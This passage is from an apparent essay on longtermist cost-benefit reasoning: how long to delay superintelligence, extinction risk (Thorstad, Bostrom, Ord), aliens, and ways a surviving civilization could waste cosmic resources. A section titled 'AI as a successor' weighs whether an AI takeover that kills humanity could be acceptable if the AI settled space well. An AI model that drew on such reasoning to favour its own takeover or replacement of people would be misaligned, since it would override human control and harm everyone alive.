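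A century is still a long time by political standards, and Bostrom's formula can be used to calculate how long it is still worth waiting. In the impersonal case, *m*<sub>0</sub> becomes the yearly risk to civilization instead of to a person, and *m*<sub>1</sub> becomes zero because a successful launch ends the danger. The table compares the best waits when the risk of a fatal launch starts at 20%. The second column has Bostrom's results, and the other two come from putting the new rates into his formula.

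| Yearly fall in launch risk | Only existing people count | All future lives count, 1 in 10,000 yearly danger | All future lives count, cosmic rate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | 300 years | 1,600 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 51 years | 175 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 10 years | 29 years |

Multiplying the loss from each year of delay by 500,000 shortens the best wait only by a factor of three to five, because steady research removes most of the risk fairly soon. The larger loss cuts off only the later years, when little risk is left to remove. But research may not stay steady for decades. Once it stops making the launch safer, each further year of waiting only adds danger.

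The calculation also assumes that expansion ends the danger, perhaps because people would live too far apart for one disaster to kill them all. That is plausible for an asteroid impact or a pandemic on Earth, but less so for a hostile AI that could follow them. If the risk stayed at 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving the 2.5 million years it takes light to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would be about 10<sup>−109</sup>. Delay would then lose almost no expected value, because the civilization would have had almost no chance of achieving that value even without delay.

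### Others who might arrive first

Even a short delay matters when rival groups on Earth are competing to expand. If two groups can build equally fast ships, the one that leaves a year earlier reaches every galaxy a year earlier and could claim them all. The later group could then end up with nothing, even though a year's delay hardly changes the total available to the two groups.

Whether that is a loss for the world depends on how well the faster group would use the galaxies. Suppose a pause adds a 10% chance that a less careful group gets there first, and that its future would score 0.5 less on the scale from extinction to a best feasible future. The expected loss is 0.05, the same as the loss from 250 million years of cosmic expansion at the present rate. Bostrom lists several ways a pause on AI could have this effect. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, less cooperative states,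 secret programmes or the military. But each group can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, they will all cut back on safety. The argument is strongest when it rests on good evidence that a rival would do worse, rather than on dislike of the rival.

Aliens might also reach cosmic resources before we do. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Robin Hanson and co-authors (2021) model "grabby" civilizations, which expand quickly and prevent others from arising in the space they take. Humans seem to have appeared very early, given how long some stars will keep shining. Grabby civilizations would explain this, because they would fill the space where later species could otherwise arise. Hanson and his co-authors estimate that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

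If both sides expand at the same speed and would meet after *T* years, leaving one year late moves the meeting point half a year's travel closer to Earth. For a civilization with such neighbours on every side, the share of its volume lost is about

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx 3\times\frac{1}{2T}.$$

If we ignore the expansion of space, the loss from each year of delay is between one part in 1.3 billion and one part in 130 million, or roughly 4 to 40 times the cosmic rate. This is still so small that raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth at least a million years of delay.

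Grabby neighbours would affect how many galaxies humanity could settle far more than how much it loses by starting late. Hanson and his co-authors estimate that each such civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, compared with the 20 billion that Ord counts as reachable. If the neighbours would use their galaxies well, someone who values good lives wherever they occur has little reason to regret the difference. Charlie Guthmann notes in a comment on Barnett's essay that human expansion could likewise prevent alien civilizations from ever evolving.

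### Pauses that never end

A short delay may become permanent. If a pause has a 1% chance of never ending, and expansion would otherwise have gone well, the expected loss equals that of a 50-million-year delay. The pause would have to raise the chance of a good outcome by more than one percentage point to be worth that risk.

Bostrom describes how people might keep postponing expansion without ever choosing to delay it that long. People often care much more about what happens today than next year. They might therefore reach each planned launch date and postpone again, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. This could happen even if everyone's preferences were consistent over time. Suppose that those in charge are always fairly young and healthy, and would gain from waiting a few decades. By the time those decades have passed, a new group is in charge with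 the same reason to wait.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably stop such drift, so he worries most about a single dominant power or a strong international body with wide discretion over timing. A leading developer can pause alone only until its competitors catch up. A worldwide ban would leave nowhere for the work to continue, so it would be more effective but also more likely to last too long.

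But "permanent" has to mean a very long time. A 10,000-year ban would last longer than recorded history, yet we would lose only one part in 500,000 of the reachable galaxies. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doubts that even a totalitarian regime could last very long without superintelligence to maintain it. If that is right, most of the damage from a long ban comes from leaving people exposed to other dangers. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving a 10,000-year ban is about 37%.

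### Whether an earlier start brings an earlier end

We have so far assumed that starting sooner means less time in danger, but it could instead mean reaching the next danger sooner. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, shows that the value of speed depends on when human history would end if all progress came a year earlier.

Let *v*(*t*) be the value of a year at time *t*, and let history end at time *τ*. If progress comes a year earlier but the end stays where it was, humanity skips a year at today's level and gains a year at the final level. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity skips a year at today's level and gains nothing in return. The change in total value is approximately

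$$\Delta V \approx \begin{cases} v(\tau)-v(\text{now}) & \text{if the end stays fixed,}\\ -\,v(\text{now}) & \text{if the end also comes a year earlier.}\end{cases}$$

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord illustrates the second case with a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery, perhaps a weapon more destructive than nuclear bombs and easier to make. Faster research would only make the discovery happen sooner.

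He concludes that our ignorance about which case we are in undermines the argument for speed. Uncertainty between these two cases alone would not undermine it if the final level is much higher than today's, because at even odds the large possible gain outweighs the small possible loss. The argument fails if bringing all progress forward by a year might bring the end forward by more than a year, for instance because safety research can't keep up. If the end comes two years earlier, humanity loses a year at the final level as well as one at today's.

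Waiting adds risk when a danger depends on the passage of time rather than on human progress. Galaxies recede and asteroids arrive on dates that progress doesn't change, so a later start puts more galaxies out of reach and lengthens exposure to asteroids. A lethal invention depends on research, so pausing that research postpones the danger too. The 500,000-fold figure therefore applies only to risks that build up while people wait. Many risks depend on both time and progress. The chance of nuclear war, for example, accumulates each year, but new weapons can change it.

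Faster progress might even delay extinction. Bostrom cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which people become able to build dangerous technologies before they are rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth shortens that stage, so it can improve the odds of long-term survival even while it raises near-term risk.

Ord proposes learning more about how progress and extinction are connected, or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. If people brought safety research forward by a year but didn't speed up the dangerous invention, they would get the benefit of delaying the invention by a year without having to wait.

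## What extinction would cost

On a scale where extinction scores 0 and a best feasible future scores 1, the loss from extinction is the expected value of the future that people would otherwise have had, since nobody knows which future that would be. The loss would be 1 only if survival guaranteed a best feasible future. If survival leads on average to a future worth 0.9, the loss is close to that maximum. If a mediocre future is by far the most likely result and the average is only 0.1, the loss is 0.1, and cutting the probability of extinction by one percentage point gains 0.001.

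If value is proportional to resources, a tenth is still as much as 2 billion well-used galaxies would be worth, not counting the deaths of everyone alive at the time. The discount hardly matters when the choice is between preventing extinction and building a hospital, but it matters a lot when the alternative is making the future less mediocre.

Even that average may overstate the value of averting a catastrophe, because the worlds that would otherwise suffer one are probably worse than average. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 0.19 if it survives. The badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 0.01. The average future is worth 0.10, but 38 of every 40 catastrophes strike the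 badly run world. Averting one therefore most likely saves a future worth 0.01, and the expected value of the future saved is only 0.019.

The size of this discount depends on how an action reduces the risk. The discount applies in full if the action removes the same fraction of the risk in both worlds. If it instead took one percentage point off the risk in each, it would save both worlds equally often, and the average would go back to 0.10. Worlds at greater risk might also have more valuable futures if they survive. For example, if far more efficient AI algorithms are possible, AI could become dangerous sooner, but a surviving civilization could also create more value with the same computers. MacAskill and Trammell think the discount is better supported than this opposing effect, though they call the matter debatable.

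### Bostrom's rule of thumb

Maxipok is short for maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", one without existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2013 case for it is mostly arithmetic. He starts from a deliberately modest future in which nobody leaves Earth, a billion people live on it at any time, and it stays habitable for another billion years. If each life lasts a century, that makes

$$\frac{10^{9}\times 10^{9}}{10^{2}} = 10^{16}$$

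lives. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then save 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation. No ordinary charity could hope to save a hundred million people, and settling other stars would make the number far larger still.

Bostrom recommends maxipok as at best a rule of thumb for setting priorities, because people clearly have moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. Applying it also involves considering how likely the worst case is. Some risk of extinction always remains, so a rule that considered only the worst case would, he points out, have us all live as if there were no tomorrow.

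The arithmetic holds only if the future lives are good and people who escape the present danger go on to enjoy the whole billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the second assumption.

### When every century is dangerous

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a model of Ord's. Each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and each brings a probability *r* of extinction. Humanity survives *i* centuries in a row with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>, so the expected value of the future is

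$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^{i} = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

If the risk stays at 0.1% a century, the future is worth 999 centuries like this one, but if it stays at 20%, the future is worth only four. Many of the people most worried about extinction put this century's risk near 20% (Ord says one in six), and if it stayed that high, there would be very little future to protect.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it brings this century's *v* plus the future *V*, which together come to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

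$$fr\times\frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

The level of risk cancels out because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less future to save, and these effects balance exactly. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%, and abolishing this century's risk is worth one century. Measured per percentage point, pessimism about risk weakens the case for prevention, since taking one point off a 20% risk gains 0.05*v*, compared with 0.5*v* for one point off a 2% risk.

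Later centuries may well be worth more than this one, but at a risk of 20% a century, that growth adds surprisingly little to the value of reducing risk. A 10% cut in this century's risk gains 0.1*v* if value stays constant, 0.5*v* if the *N*th century from now is worth *N* times as much as this one, and 4.5*v* if it is worth *N*<sup>2</sup> times as much. Settling space at a steady speed would fill a volume that grows as *N*<sup>3</sup>, and if value grows at the same rate, the gain is about 60*v*. Growth adds far more if the world is already fairly safe. At a risk of 0.2% a century, the three figures that assume growth become 50*v*, about 50,000*v* and about 75 million *v*.

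Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's hundred million lives. A billion years is ten million centuries. If the risk per century is constant, it must stay below about 1.8 in a million (he gives 1.6) for humanity to have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of lasting that long. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists expect this century. Even one millionth of a percentage point would therefore require ten million centuries of almost perfect safety.

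Thorstad also reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years if humanity avoided extinction. If the biological risk is 2% a century, each year of life saved costs 12.5 cents. But if other dangers bring the total risk to 20% a century, many of the future lives saved from a plague will be lost to another catastrophe, and the cost rises to $50. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved.

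### If the danger is temporary

Most people who think the risk of extinction is high this century expect it to fall and stay low if humanity survives. They think humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, when people have the power to destroy themselves and haven't yet learned to control it.

*High risk, low reward* includes a model of this too. Let the danger last *N* centuries, and let *V*<sub>safe</sub> be the value of the future once it has passed. Nearly all the gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* then comes from the term

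$$r(1-r)^{N-1} f\,V_{\text{safe}}.$$

The table shows the gain from a 10% cut in risk when the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period. The first three rows are Thorstad's, and the last uses his formula with a much lower risk after that period.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
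| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 27*v* | 0.1*v* |
| One in ten million | 160,000*v* | 27,000*v* | 3.7*v* |

So the large figure holds again if the danger is brief and the safety afterwards is very nearly complete. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces that risk for a weekend and should spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

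Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting lasting safety too weak. Ord hopes that humanity will become more mature, patient and united. But if all countries merged into one state, the constituency of a government that now represents 5% of the world's people would grow only 20-fold, and the constituencies of the Chinese and Indian governments, with over 15% each, would grow less than sevenfold. The risk has to fall by a far larger factor. In Aschenbrenner's growth model, richer societies buy more safety, but the danger comes from consumption, whereas the pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might end the danger by putting civilization under a single authority. This is a large omission because many pessimists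 have something like that in mind.

The best reply to Thorstad is that the stakes can be very high even for someone who is not confident in lasting safety. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that the large figure disappears only if the probability of a future falls as fast as its value rises, and that anyone with some doubt about this still faces very high stakes. Someone who gives the scenario in the bottom left of the table a 1% chance, and otherwise expects a 20% risk for ever, should value the 10% cut at about 1,600*v*. To bring that value down to near 0.1*v*, they would have to put the chance below one in a million, and it is hard to see what could justify that much confidence about the distant future.

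The doubt matters, though, only if it includes some credence that this century is unusually dangerous and later ones won't be. Being unsure whether a constant risk is 20% or 0.2% doesn't change the gain, which is *fv* at either level. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply that rejects Thorstad's conclusion, notes that economists have long discounted the future because everyone might be dead by then. Using a fixed discount rate means assuming that the danger never changes, which is the point in dispute.

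Thorstad is right, then, that a high risk of extinction is not by itself a reason to think that preventing it is astronomically valuable. His argument matters most for choosing between preventing extinction and helping people now. It matters less for comparing extinction with misuse, because a civilization likely to die out soon also has less to gain from using its galaxies well. MacAskill and Trammell therefore leave the chance of surviving later centuries out of their comparison, since it multiplies both sides equally as long as present choices don't affect it.

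### Who might come after us

Extinction scores 0 only if no valuable successor replaces humanity, and one might evolve after *Homo sapiens* dies out. A pandemic could kill every human but spare the other animals, which would still have hundreds of millions of years to evolve. MacAskill and Trammell think another species would then be more likely than not to develop a civilization. If that civilization began expanding into space 200 million years from now and used the stars as well as humans would have, extinction would do no more harm than a delay of that length, which Ord's figures imply would lose only about 4% of the galaxies.

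They admit that this estimate is a guess. Animals have lived on Earth for more than half a billion years and have produced one technological species. A large enough asteroid might also leave nothing from which a second could evolve.

They put the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe, if nobody from Earth did, at about even. To see how this changes the value of human survival, let *f* be the expected value of the human future without aliens, let *f*\* be the value of the best feasible one, and let *A* be the share of our resources that aliens would use in our absence. Assume that value is proportional to resources, that aliens use them as well as we do, and that the two civilizations split whatever both could reach. MacAskill and Trammell then replace the ratio *f*/*f*\* with

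$$F = \frac{f - fA/2}{f^{*} - fA/2}.$$

With *f* = 0.1, *f*\* = 1 and *A* = 0.5, this gives 0.075/0.975, or about 0.077 instead of 0.1.

The formula subtracts the resources that humanity would deny the aliens, but it seems to leave out those that the aliens would deny humanity. The two civilizations together use all the resources if people survive, and aliens use half if people die out. Since both use resources equally well, human survival adds half of 0.1, which is 0.05, and not 0.075. The value of a best feasible future also falls, to 0.725, because humanity gets only three quarters of the resources, so the corrected ratio is about 0.069. Either way, aliens like us reduce the loss from extinction, and on these numbers they halve it.

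On the same numbers, one kind of AI takeover would also be worse than extinction. If an AI killed everyone and filled the galaxies with worthless structures, it would take a quarter of the resources from aliens who would have used them. The outcome would be 0.025 worse than if humanity had died out and nothing from Earth had expanded into space.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that aliens would not use the galaxies as well as we would, at least by our own values. What we would value after careful reflection probably depends in part on human brains and culture, so it should overlap more with the values of our descendants than with those of another species. But we have only one example of a technological species. If concern for others grows out of the need to cooperate, any species able to build starships may have a good deal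 of it.

### AI as a successor

Barnett thinks that if AI destroyed humanity, the AI systems responsible would still exist, and he expects them to build their own civilization and settle space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the 8 billion people killed, but the resources of space would still be used.

He offers this as a strict reading of Bostrom's argument, which he takes to be about the end of all intelligent life. But Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers severe, permanent losses that intelligent life survives, so an AI takeover could still count as an existential risk, depending on how the AI systems used the galaxies.

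AI systems that took over from humans might feel nothing. Bostrom calls such a world a "Disneyland without children". Barnett answers that this fear assumes biology has some special property that computers could never reproduce, which he considers a confusion. But even if computers could host minds, the particular systems that took over might not have minds worth having. Dylan Richardson, replying to Barnett, suggests that they might have only brief experiences that end with each task, or form one enormous mind, or feel mostly agony.

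An AI that replaced us might also want the wrong things. If it had no interest in welfare, it would create good lives only by accident, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that it might make vast numbers of digital minds as tools and have no reason to care how they felt. Human descendants could fail in these ways too. If the human future is worth only 0.1 on average, a replacement has to reach only 0.1 for the takeover to cause no loss on the cosmic scale.

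Still, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two futures were equally valuable. The commenter Denkenberger points out that their values would have to differ by less than one part in a billion for the deaths of 8 billion people to be the main thing at stake. Barnett replies that preventing a takeover might only postpone it, extending human control for a period that is very short by astronomical standards. Denkenberger answers that even a tiny chance of keeping control permanently would be enough. Suppose that the future could hold 10<sup>23</sup> lives, the figure Barnett takes from Bostrom, that human control would make it 10% better, and that preventing a takeover has a one-in-a-billion chance of securing that control permanently. The expected gain is still equivalent to 10<sup>13</sup> lives, over a thousand times the present population. The stakes of a takeover therefore probably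 extend far beyond the people alive today, although the same calculation would favour AI control if AI systems would use the galaxies better.

Replacement also requires successors that can manage without us. Toby Tremlett raises the case of someone using AI to make a biological weapon while AI systems still depend on people to run the power stations. If the weapon killed everyone, the AI systems would stop soon afterwards.

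### Futures worse than nothing

In the discussion so far, the future has had a positive expected value. But a future full of suffering would have negative value. If such futures were likely enough or bad enough, the expected value would also be negative, and extinction would on average prevent a loss.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine this possibility on the assumption that welfare adds up across all sentient beings and that creating happy lives is good. Projecting today's world across the galaxies doesn't give a clear answer. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals probably have lives that are not, and small wild animals, which vastly outnumber both, often die painfully soon after birth. The total is positive when they weight each creature by its number of neurons, but negative when they use the square root of that number, which gives small animals more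 weight.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz then ask what powerful beings of the future would want. Those beings might value what we would value after reflection, something we are indifferent to, or exactly what we would most want to avoid. The last is by far the least likely, because few possible goals are the exact opposite of ours. Powerful beings will therefore probably create good things on purpose more often than bad ones. The argument is weaker for harm done as a side effect. Farmers built factory farms because people wanted cheap meat, even if nobody wanted animals to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think deliberate good could still outweigh accidental harm, because the same resources would produce far more welfare in minds designed to be happy than incidental harm in minds designed for work.

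Surviving now would let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space, but this option appears to be worth little. In one model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, it adds only 0.07. Descendants good enough to call off a bad expansion would probably have expanded fairly well anyway, and cruel or indifferent ones would not call it off.

Someone pessimistic about humanity may still want it to survive if its replacements would be worse. Suppose human settlement would do net harm, other settlers would do *x* times as much, and the probability that they would come if humanity died out is *p*. Saving humanity then reduces the expected harm only if *px* > 1. If *p* is 50%, the other settlers would have to do more than twice as much harm as humans, and nobody has good evidence that they would.

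Brauner and Grosse-Holz also rely partly on side benefits. Work against pandemics and nuclear war also prevents disasters that would kill hundreds of millions and leave the survivors with worse institutions and values. They estimate that preventing these disasters adds about half as much long-run value as preventing extinction. They conclude that reducing extinction risk is good on most views that judge actions by their consequences, and roughly neutral for the most sceptical person they can construct, who is certain that preventing suffering has overwhelming priority.

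Longtermist critics reply that this priority deserves more weight than the essay gives it. If happiness and suffering add up, enough lives that are barely worth living can make up for any number of people in torment, which many of us find very hard to accept. The critics also argue that suffering is easier to produce than value. Intense pain is bad on its own, but many people think a really good life needs freedom, knowledge, friendship and much else together, so a careless civilization could produce intense suffering without producing good lives. The agreement of future people would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because groups that favour spreading life tend to leave more descendants whether or not they are right. Anyone who wants side benefits such as more international cooperation can work on them directly.

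This criticism is strong against any claim that survival is good on every reasonable view, but it is weaker evidence that the expected future is negative, because it depends on a moral weighting that most people may not share on reflection.

Caution about risk can have a similar effect. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that consequentialists should give extra weight to bad outcomes, and that this would sometimes lead them to prefer an earlier extinction. As an illustration, suppose that survival has a 90% chance of a future worth 1 and a 10% chance of one worth −5. The expected value is 0.4. One cautious rule starts from the worst outcome and squares the probability of doing better:

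$$-5 + 0.9^{2}\times 6 = -0.14.$$

That is below extinction's value of 0, even though nine out of ten outcomes are excellent. Rules like this violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom about mixing in a third prospect, so people who adopt one can't base their choices on the 0-to-1 scale alone.

Even the critics who prioritize reducing suffering argue firmly against trying to hasten extinction. An attempt would probably fail and leave a damaged, more violent world, from which they expect some of the worst futures to develop. It would also go against the wishes of nearly everyone alive because of a disputed moral theory. They recommend working to make the future less cruel if humanity survives.

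## How a surviving civilization could waste what it reaches

Even a civilization that isn't cruel could waste most of what it could reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example, common-sense utopia, has nearly everything people ask of a good society. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they have many cultures to choose from. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. People can live beyond Earth, but their society never spreads beyond the solar system.

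In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They strongly favour the utopia intuitively, but argue that this intuition is wrong.

On a linear view, where twice the resources yield twice the value if equally well used, the gamble wins easily. Even an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way and stopped there would achieve only

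$$\frac{1}{20\times 10^{9}} = 5\times 10^{-11}$$

of the value of a best feasible future. Anything better than a one in 20 billion chance of the best future would then be worth more than a guaranteed paradise across our galaxy. Common-sense utopia occupies a single star system, so it scores lower still, and the 0.0001 that Forethought gave it in an illustration stands for any tiny number. Staying in the Milky Way for ever would even be worse than setting out 150 billion years late, because the late civilization could still use the rest of our local group of galaxies.

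Calling a small common-sense utopia a waste assumes that nobody else would put the other galaxies to good use and that value keeps rising with resources. It also assumes that it is a loss when people who could have existed never do, which someone with a person-affecting view would deny. Nobody living in the utopia is worse off because it is small, so nobody there has a selfish reason to expand it.

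### Small populations and empty galaxies

Whether a small society wastes anything depends on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing. A critical-level view first subtracts a positive threshold from each person's wellbeing, then adds up the results. Suppose a star system could support either a million people with a wellbeing of 100 each or a billion people with a wellbeing of 1 each. On the total view, the larger population is ten times better, at 1 billion against 100 million. With a critical level of 2, the smaller population is worth 98 million and the larger one is worth minus 1 billion, so leaving the system empty would be better than filling it with a billion people who are glad to be alive.

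The length of lives raises the same problem. A civilization might run digital workers that exist for one pleasant task and then stop. On the total view, enough of them could make an excellent future, but on a critical-level view each one might make things worse. On variable-value views, the simplest of which was proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, each additional person adds less value as the population grows, so a small and very happy society may have little to gain from expanding.

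A civilization might also settle a tenth of the galaxies it reaches and close the rest as a permanent nature reserve. On some environmentalist views, it should not have settled even that tenth. People who give priority to preventing suffering may agree, because an empty galaxy has nobody in it to suffer. But on the total view, the reserve wastes nine tenths of the resources within reach. According to *The case for trying to make good futures better*, using only half of the resources of space well loses as much value as a 50% chance of extinction, if survival would otherwise guarantee a near-best future. By the same reasoning, the reserve is as bad as a 90% chance of extinction.

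A compromise with people who want nature to remain somewhere might require few resources. Bennett and colleagues suggest that a powerful civilization could preserve a few stars and supernovae as a public art project, giving up a small fraction of what it would lose by preserving them all. This wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks each untouched galaxy has value of its own.

### Who gets the galaxies

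Almost all the resources anyone could ever own lie outside the solar system, so the rule for claiming them matters a great deal. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that the rule will be "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to grab a resource keeps it indefinitely.

A race to claim galaxies could use up much of the resources the racers wanted. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes settlers who burn the energy of stars to send out more probes at slightly higher speeds, because whoever arrives second gets nothing. The winners might be "locust" civilizations that care only about acquiring more. The size of the loss is unclear because nobody knows how quickly settlers could harvest a star's energy. But burning energy to beat a rival is a waste on almost any view that values its other uses, except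 perhaps to someone who expects the rival to do something terrible with it.

The obvious alternative is to give everyone an equal share. Many shares would then go to people who would squander a galaxy or have no use for one. If they can sell, ownership may concentrate again. This concern is part of a dispute over AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its epilogue describes a future in which people own galaxies and some buy up other people's. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* compares this to the privatization of Russian industry after the Soviet Union fell. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and largely sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people controlled most of the wealth involved. The essay argues that the stakes are higher with galaxies, because someone with a thousand of them could live about a thousand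 times as long as someone with one.

The essay proposes either banning the sale of shares or allocating only the space within 1,000 light years now and deciding on each shell beyond it later. A commenter warns that people could copy themselves to claim more in the later rounds. The essay replies that the rules could count all of a person's copies as one person.

For someone who values equality, concentrated ownership is bad whatever the owners do. On a linear view that adds up years of life, a sale moves years from one person to another without changing the total, so it matters only if the buyer would use the galaxy better or worse than the seller. On that view, a ban on sales may waste more than allowing them, since it can leave a galaxy forever with an owner who does nothing with it. According to the essay, nearly everyone would probably find some use for their share, even if they only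 mined it and sent the output home. Mining for export seems a poor use of a galaxy millions of light years away.

### Building the wrong minds

Even if a civilization settles everything it can reach, shares it fairly and wants its inhabitants to have good lives, it still has to decide what a good life is. Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists of good experiences. Objective-list theorists add things like knowledge and friendship, which they think are good for people whether or not they bring pleasure. Preference theorists hold that wellbeing consists of getting what one wants.

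Theories of well-being rarely disagree about how to help people today, because health, education and money are good for us on all of them. Forethought compares the theories to curves that pass through the same few points and separate everywhere else. They would disagree much more about what a civilization should do if it could design new kinds of minds. It might fill the galaxies with "happiness machines", minds in constant bliss that have no friends, learn nothing and make no choices. A hedonist could consider this close to the best possible future, but on an objective-list theory it lacks almost everything valuable. If the civilization instead created people who lead full lives of effort, love and discovery, a hedonist would regret the bliss those resources could have produced. It could also design people to want only what they already have. They would be perfectly satisfied, which is ideal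 on some versions of the preference view, even if they felt very little joy.

MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they could multiply faster than people, run on less energy and survive in more places. Misuse could be much milder than the most familiar worry, which is that their owners would make them suffer. Companies might own trillions of contented digital workers and treat them like any other software. The workers might still be far worse off than they could have been. If death is bad in itself, every permanent shutdown would add to the loss. If owning a person is wrong, owning these workers would be wrong even though they are content.

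Giving digital minds full rights carries the opposite risk. If they could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters and decide almost everything. On a view that gives human values special importance, this could lose nearly everything that matters. On a hedonist view, it would also be a waste if the new majority turned out to feel nothing. MacAskill thinks we are more likely to grant too few rights than too many, partly because companies that profit from owning AI systems would have a reason to train them not to ask for any.

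### Spending everything early

An impatient civilization could use its resources well but too soon. Forethought imagines people in the year 2100 who value each successive year 2% less than the one before, although a year's happiness is really worth the same whenever it comes. They can make the next year better by one unit, at the cost of making every year from 2250 onwards worse by half a unit, for a million years. Forethought thinks they would accept, but at a 2% discount the later losses would outweigh the gain by about 1.2 to 1. If the losses begin in 2300 instead, they count for only 0.44 units, so the impatient people would accept, gaining one unit and losing about 500,000.

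MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that computing now instead of waiting for the universe to cool might be a real example of such waste, though they note that the physics is disputed. If waiting would allow more computation, even slight impatience could keep a civilization from doing it. Someone who discounted the future by one billionth a year would value a result 270 billion years away at about 10<sup>−117</sup> of what they would value the same result today, which is far too little for any gain from cooling to make up for.

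Anyone who thinks earlier lives should count for more would call the long wait the real waste, since it leaves almost everything unused for hundreds of billions of years. But advanced civilizations may be more patient. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a safe civilization has little reason to doubt that it will survive to enjoy a later reward, and that minds able to pause themselves would experience the wait as an instant. They add that an impatient civilization would probably never start a project that takes as long as settling other galaxies. This is a good reason to expect the civilizations that do settle other galaxies to be patient, though one too impatient to send ships would waste the same galaxies by staying at home.

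Forethought lists many more possible mistakes. A liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. It might fill space with copies of one ideal life, which would be a very good outcome unless variety matters, in which case the loss would be terrible. It might also worry so much about moral error that it became meddling and paranoid. Most of these choices have no safe option that is acceptable on every reasonable view.

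### One failure among many successes

Forethought doubts that a civilization that made one of these mistakes could compensate by doing everything else well, and cites past and present societies as evidence. For most of history, people lived in societies that accepted slavery or the subjugation of women, and they did so because of their beliefs rather than because they were poor. Today, farmers keep tens of billions of animals in misery each year, which Forethought thinks may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries.

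Forethought's model of this fragility treats the value of the future as a product of *N* separate factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety and the treatment of digital minds. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the others are. Then

$$V = X_1 X_2 \cdots X_N, \qquad E[V] = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{N} = 2^{-N}.$$

For three factors, the value is the volume of a box whose sides have random lengths up to 1. Each side averages one half, but the volume averages only one eighth and exceeds one half only about 3% of the time. In another of Forethought's examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021, almost entirely because of the third factor.

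With five factors, the average future is worth 1/32, or about 0.03, out of a theoretical maximum of 1. But on the scale used for comparing futures, a value of 1 means a best feasible future, which is worth less than that maximum. In this example Forethought takes the best feasible future to be at the 99.9th percentile, although its definition uses the 99.99th. The table shows results for both.

| Future | Product of five factors | Score if the 99.9th percentile is 1 | Score if the 99.99th percentile is 1 |
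|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Average | 0.031 | 0.065 | 0.049 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.072 | 0.054 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 1.34 | 1 |

With either percentile, the average future achieves about a twentieth of what was feasible. A few very good futures raise that average, and about 73% of futures fall below it.

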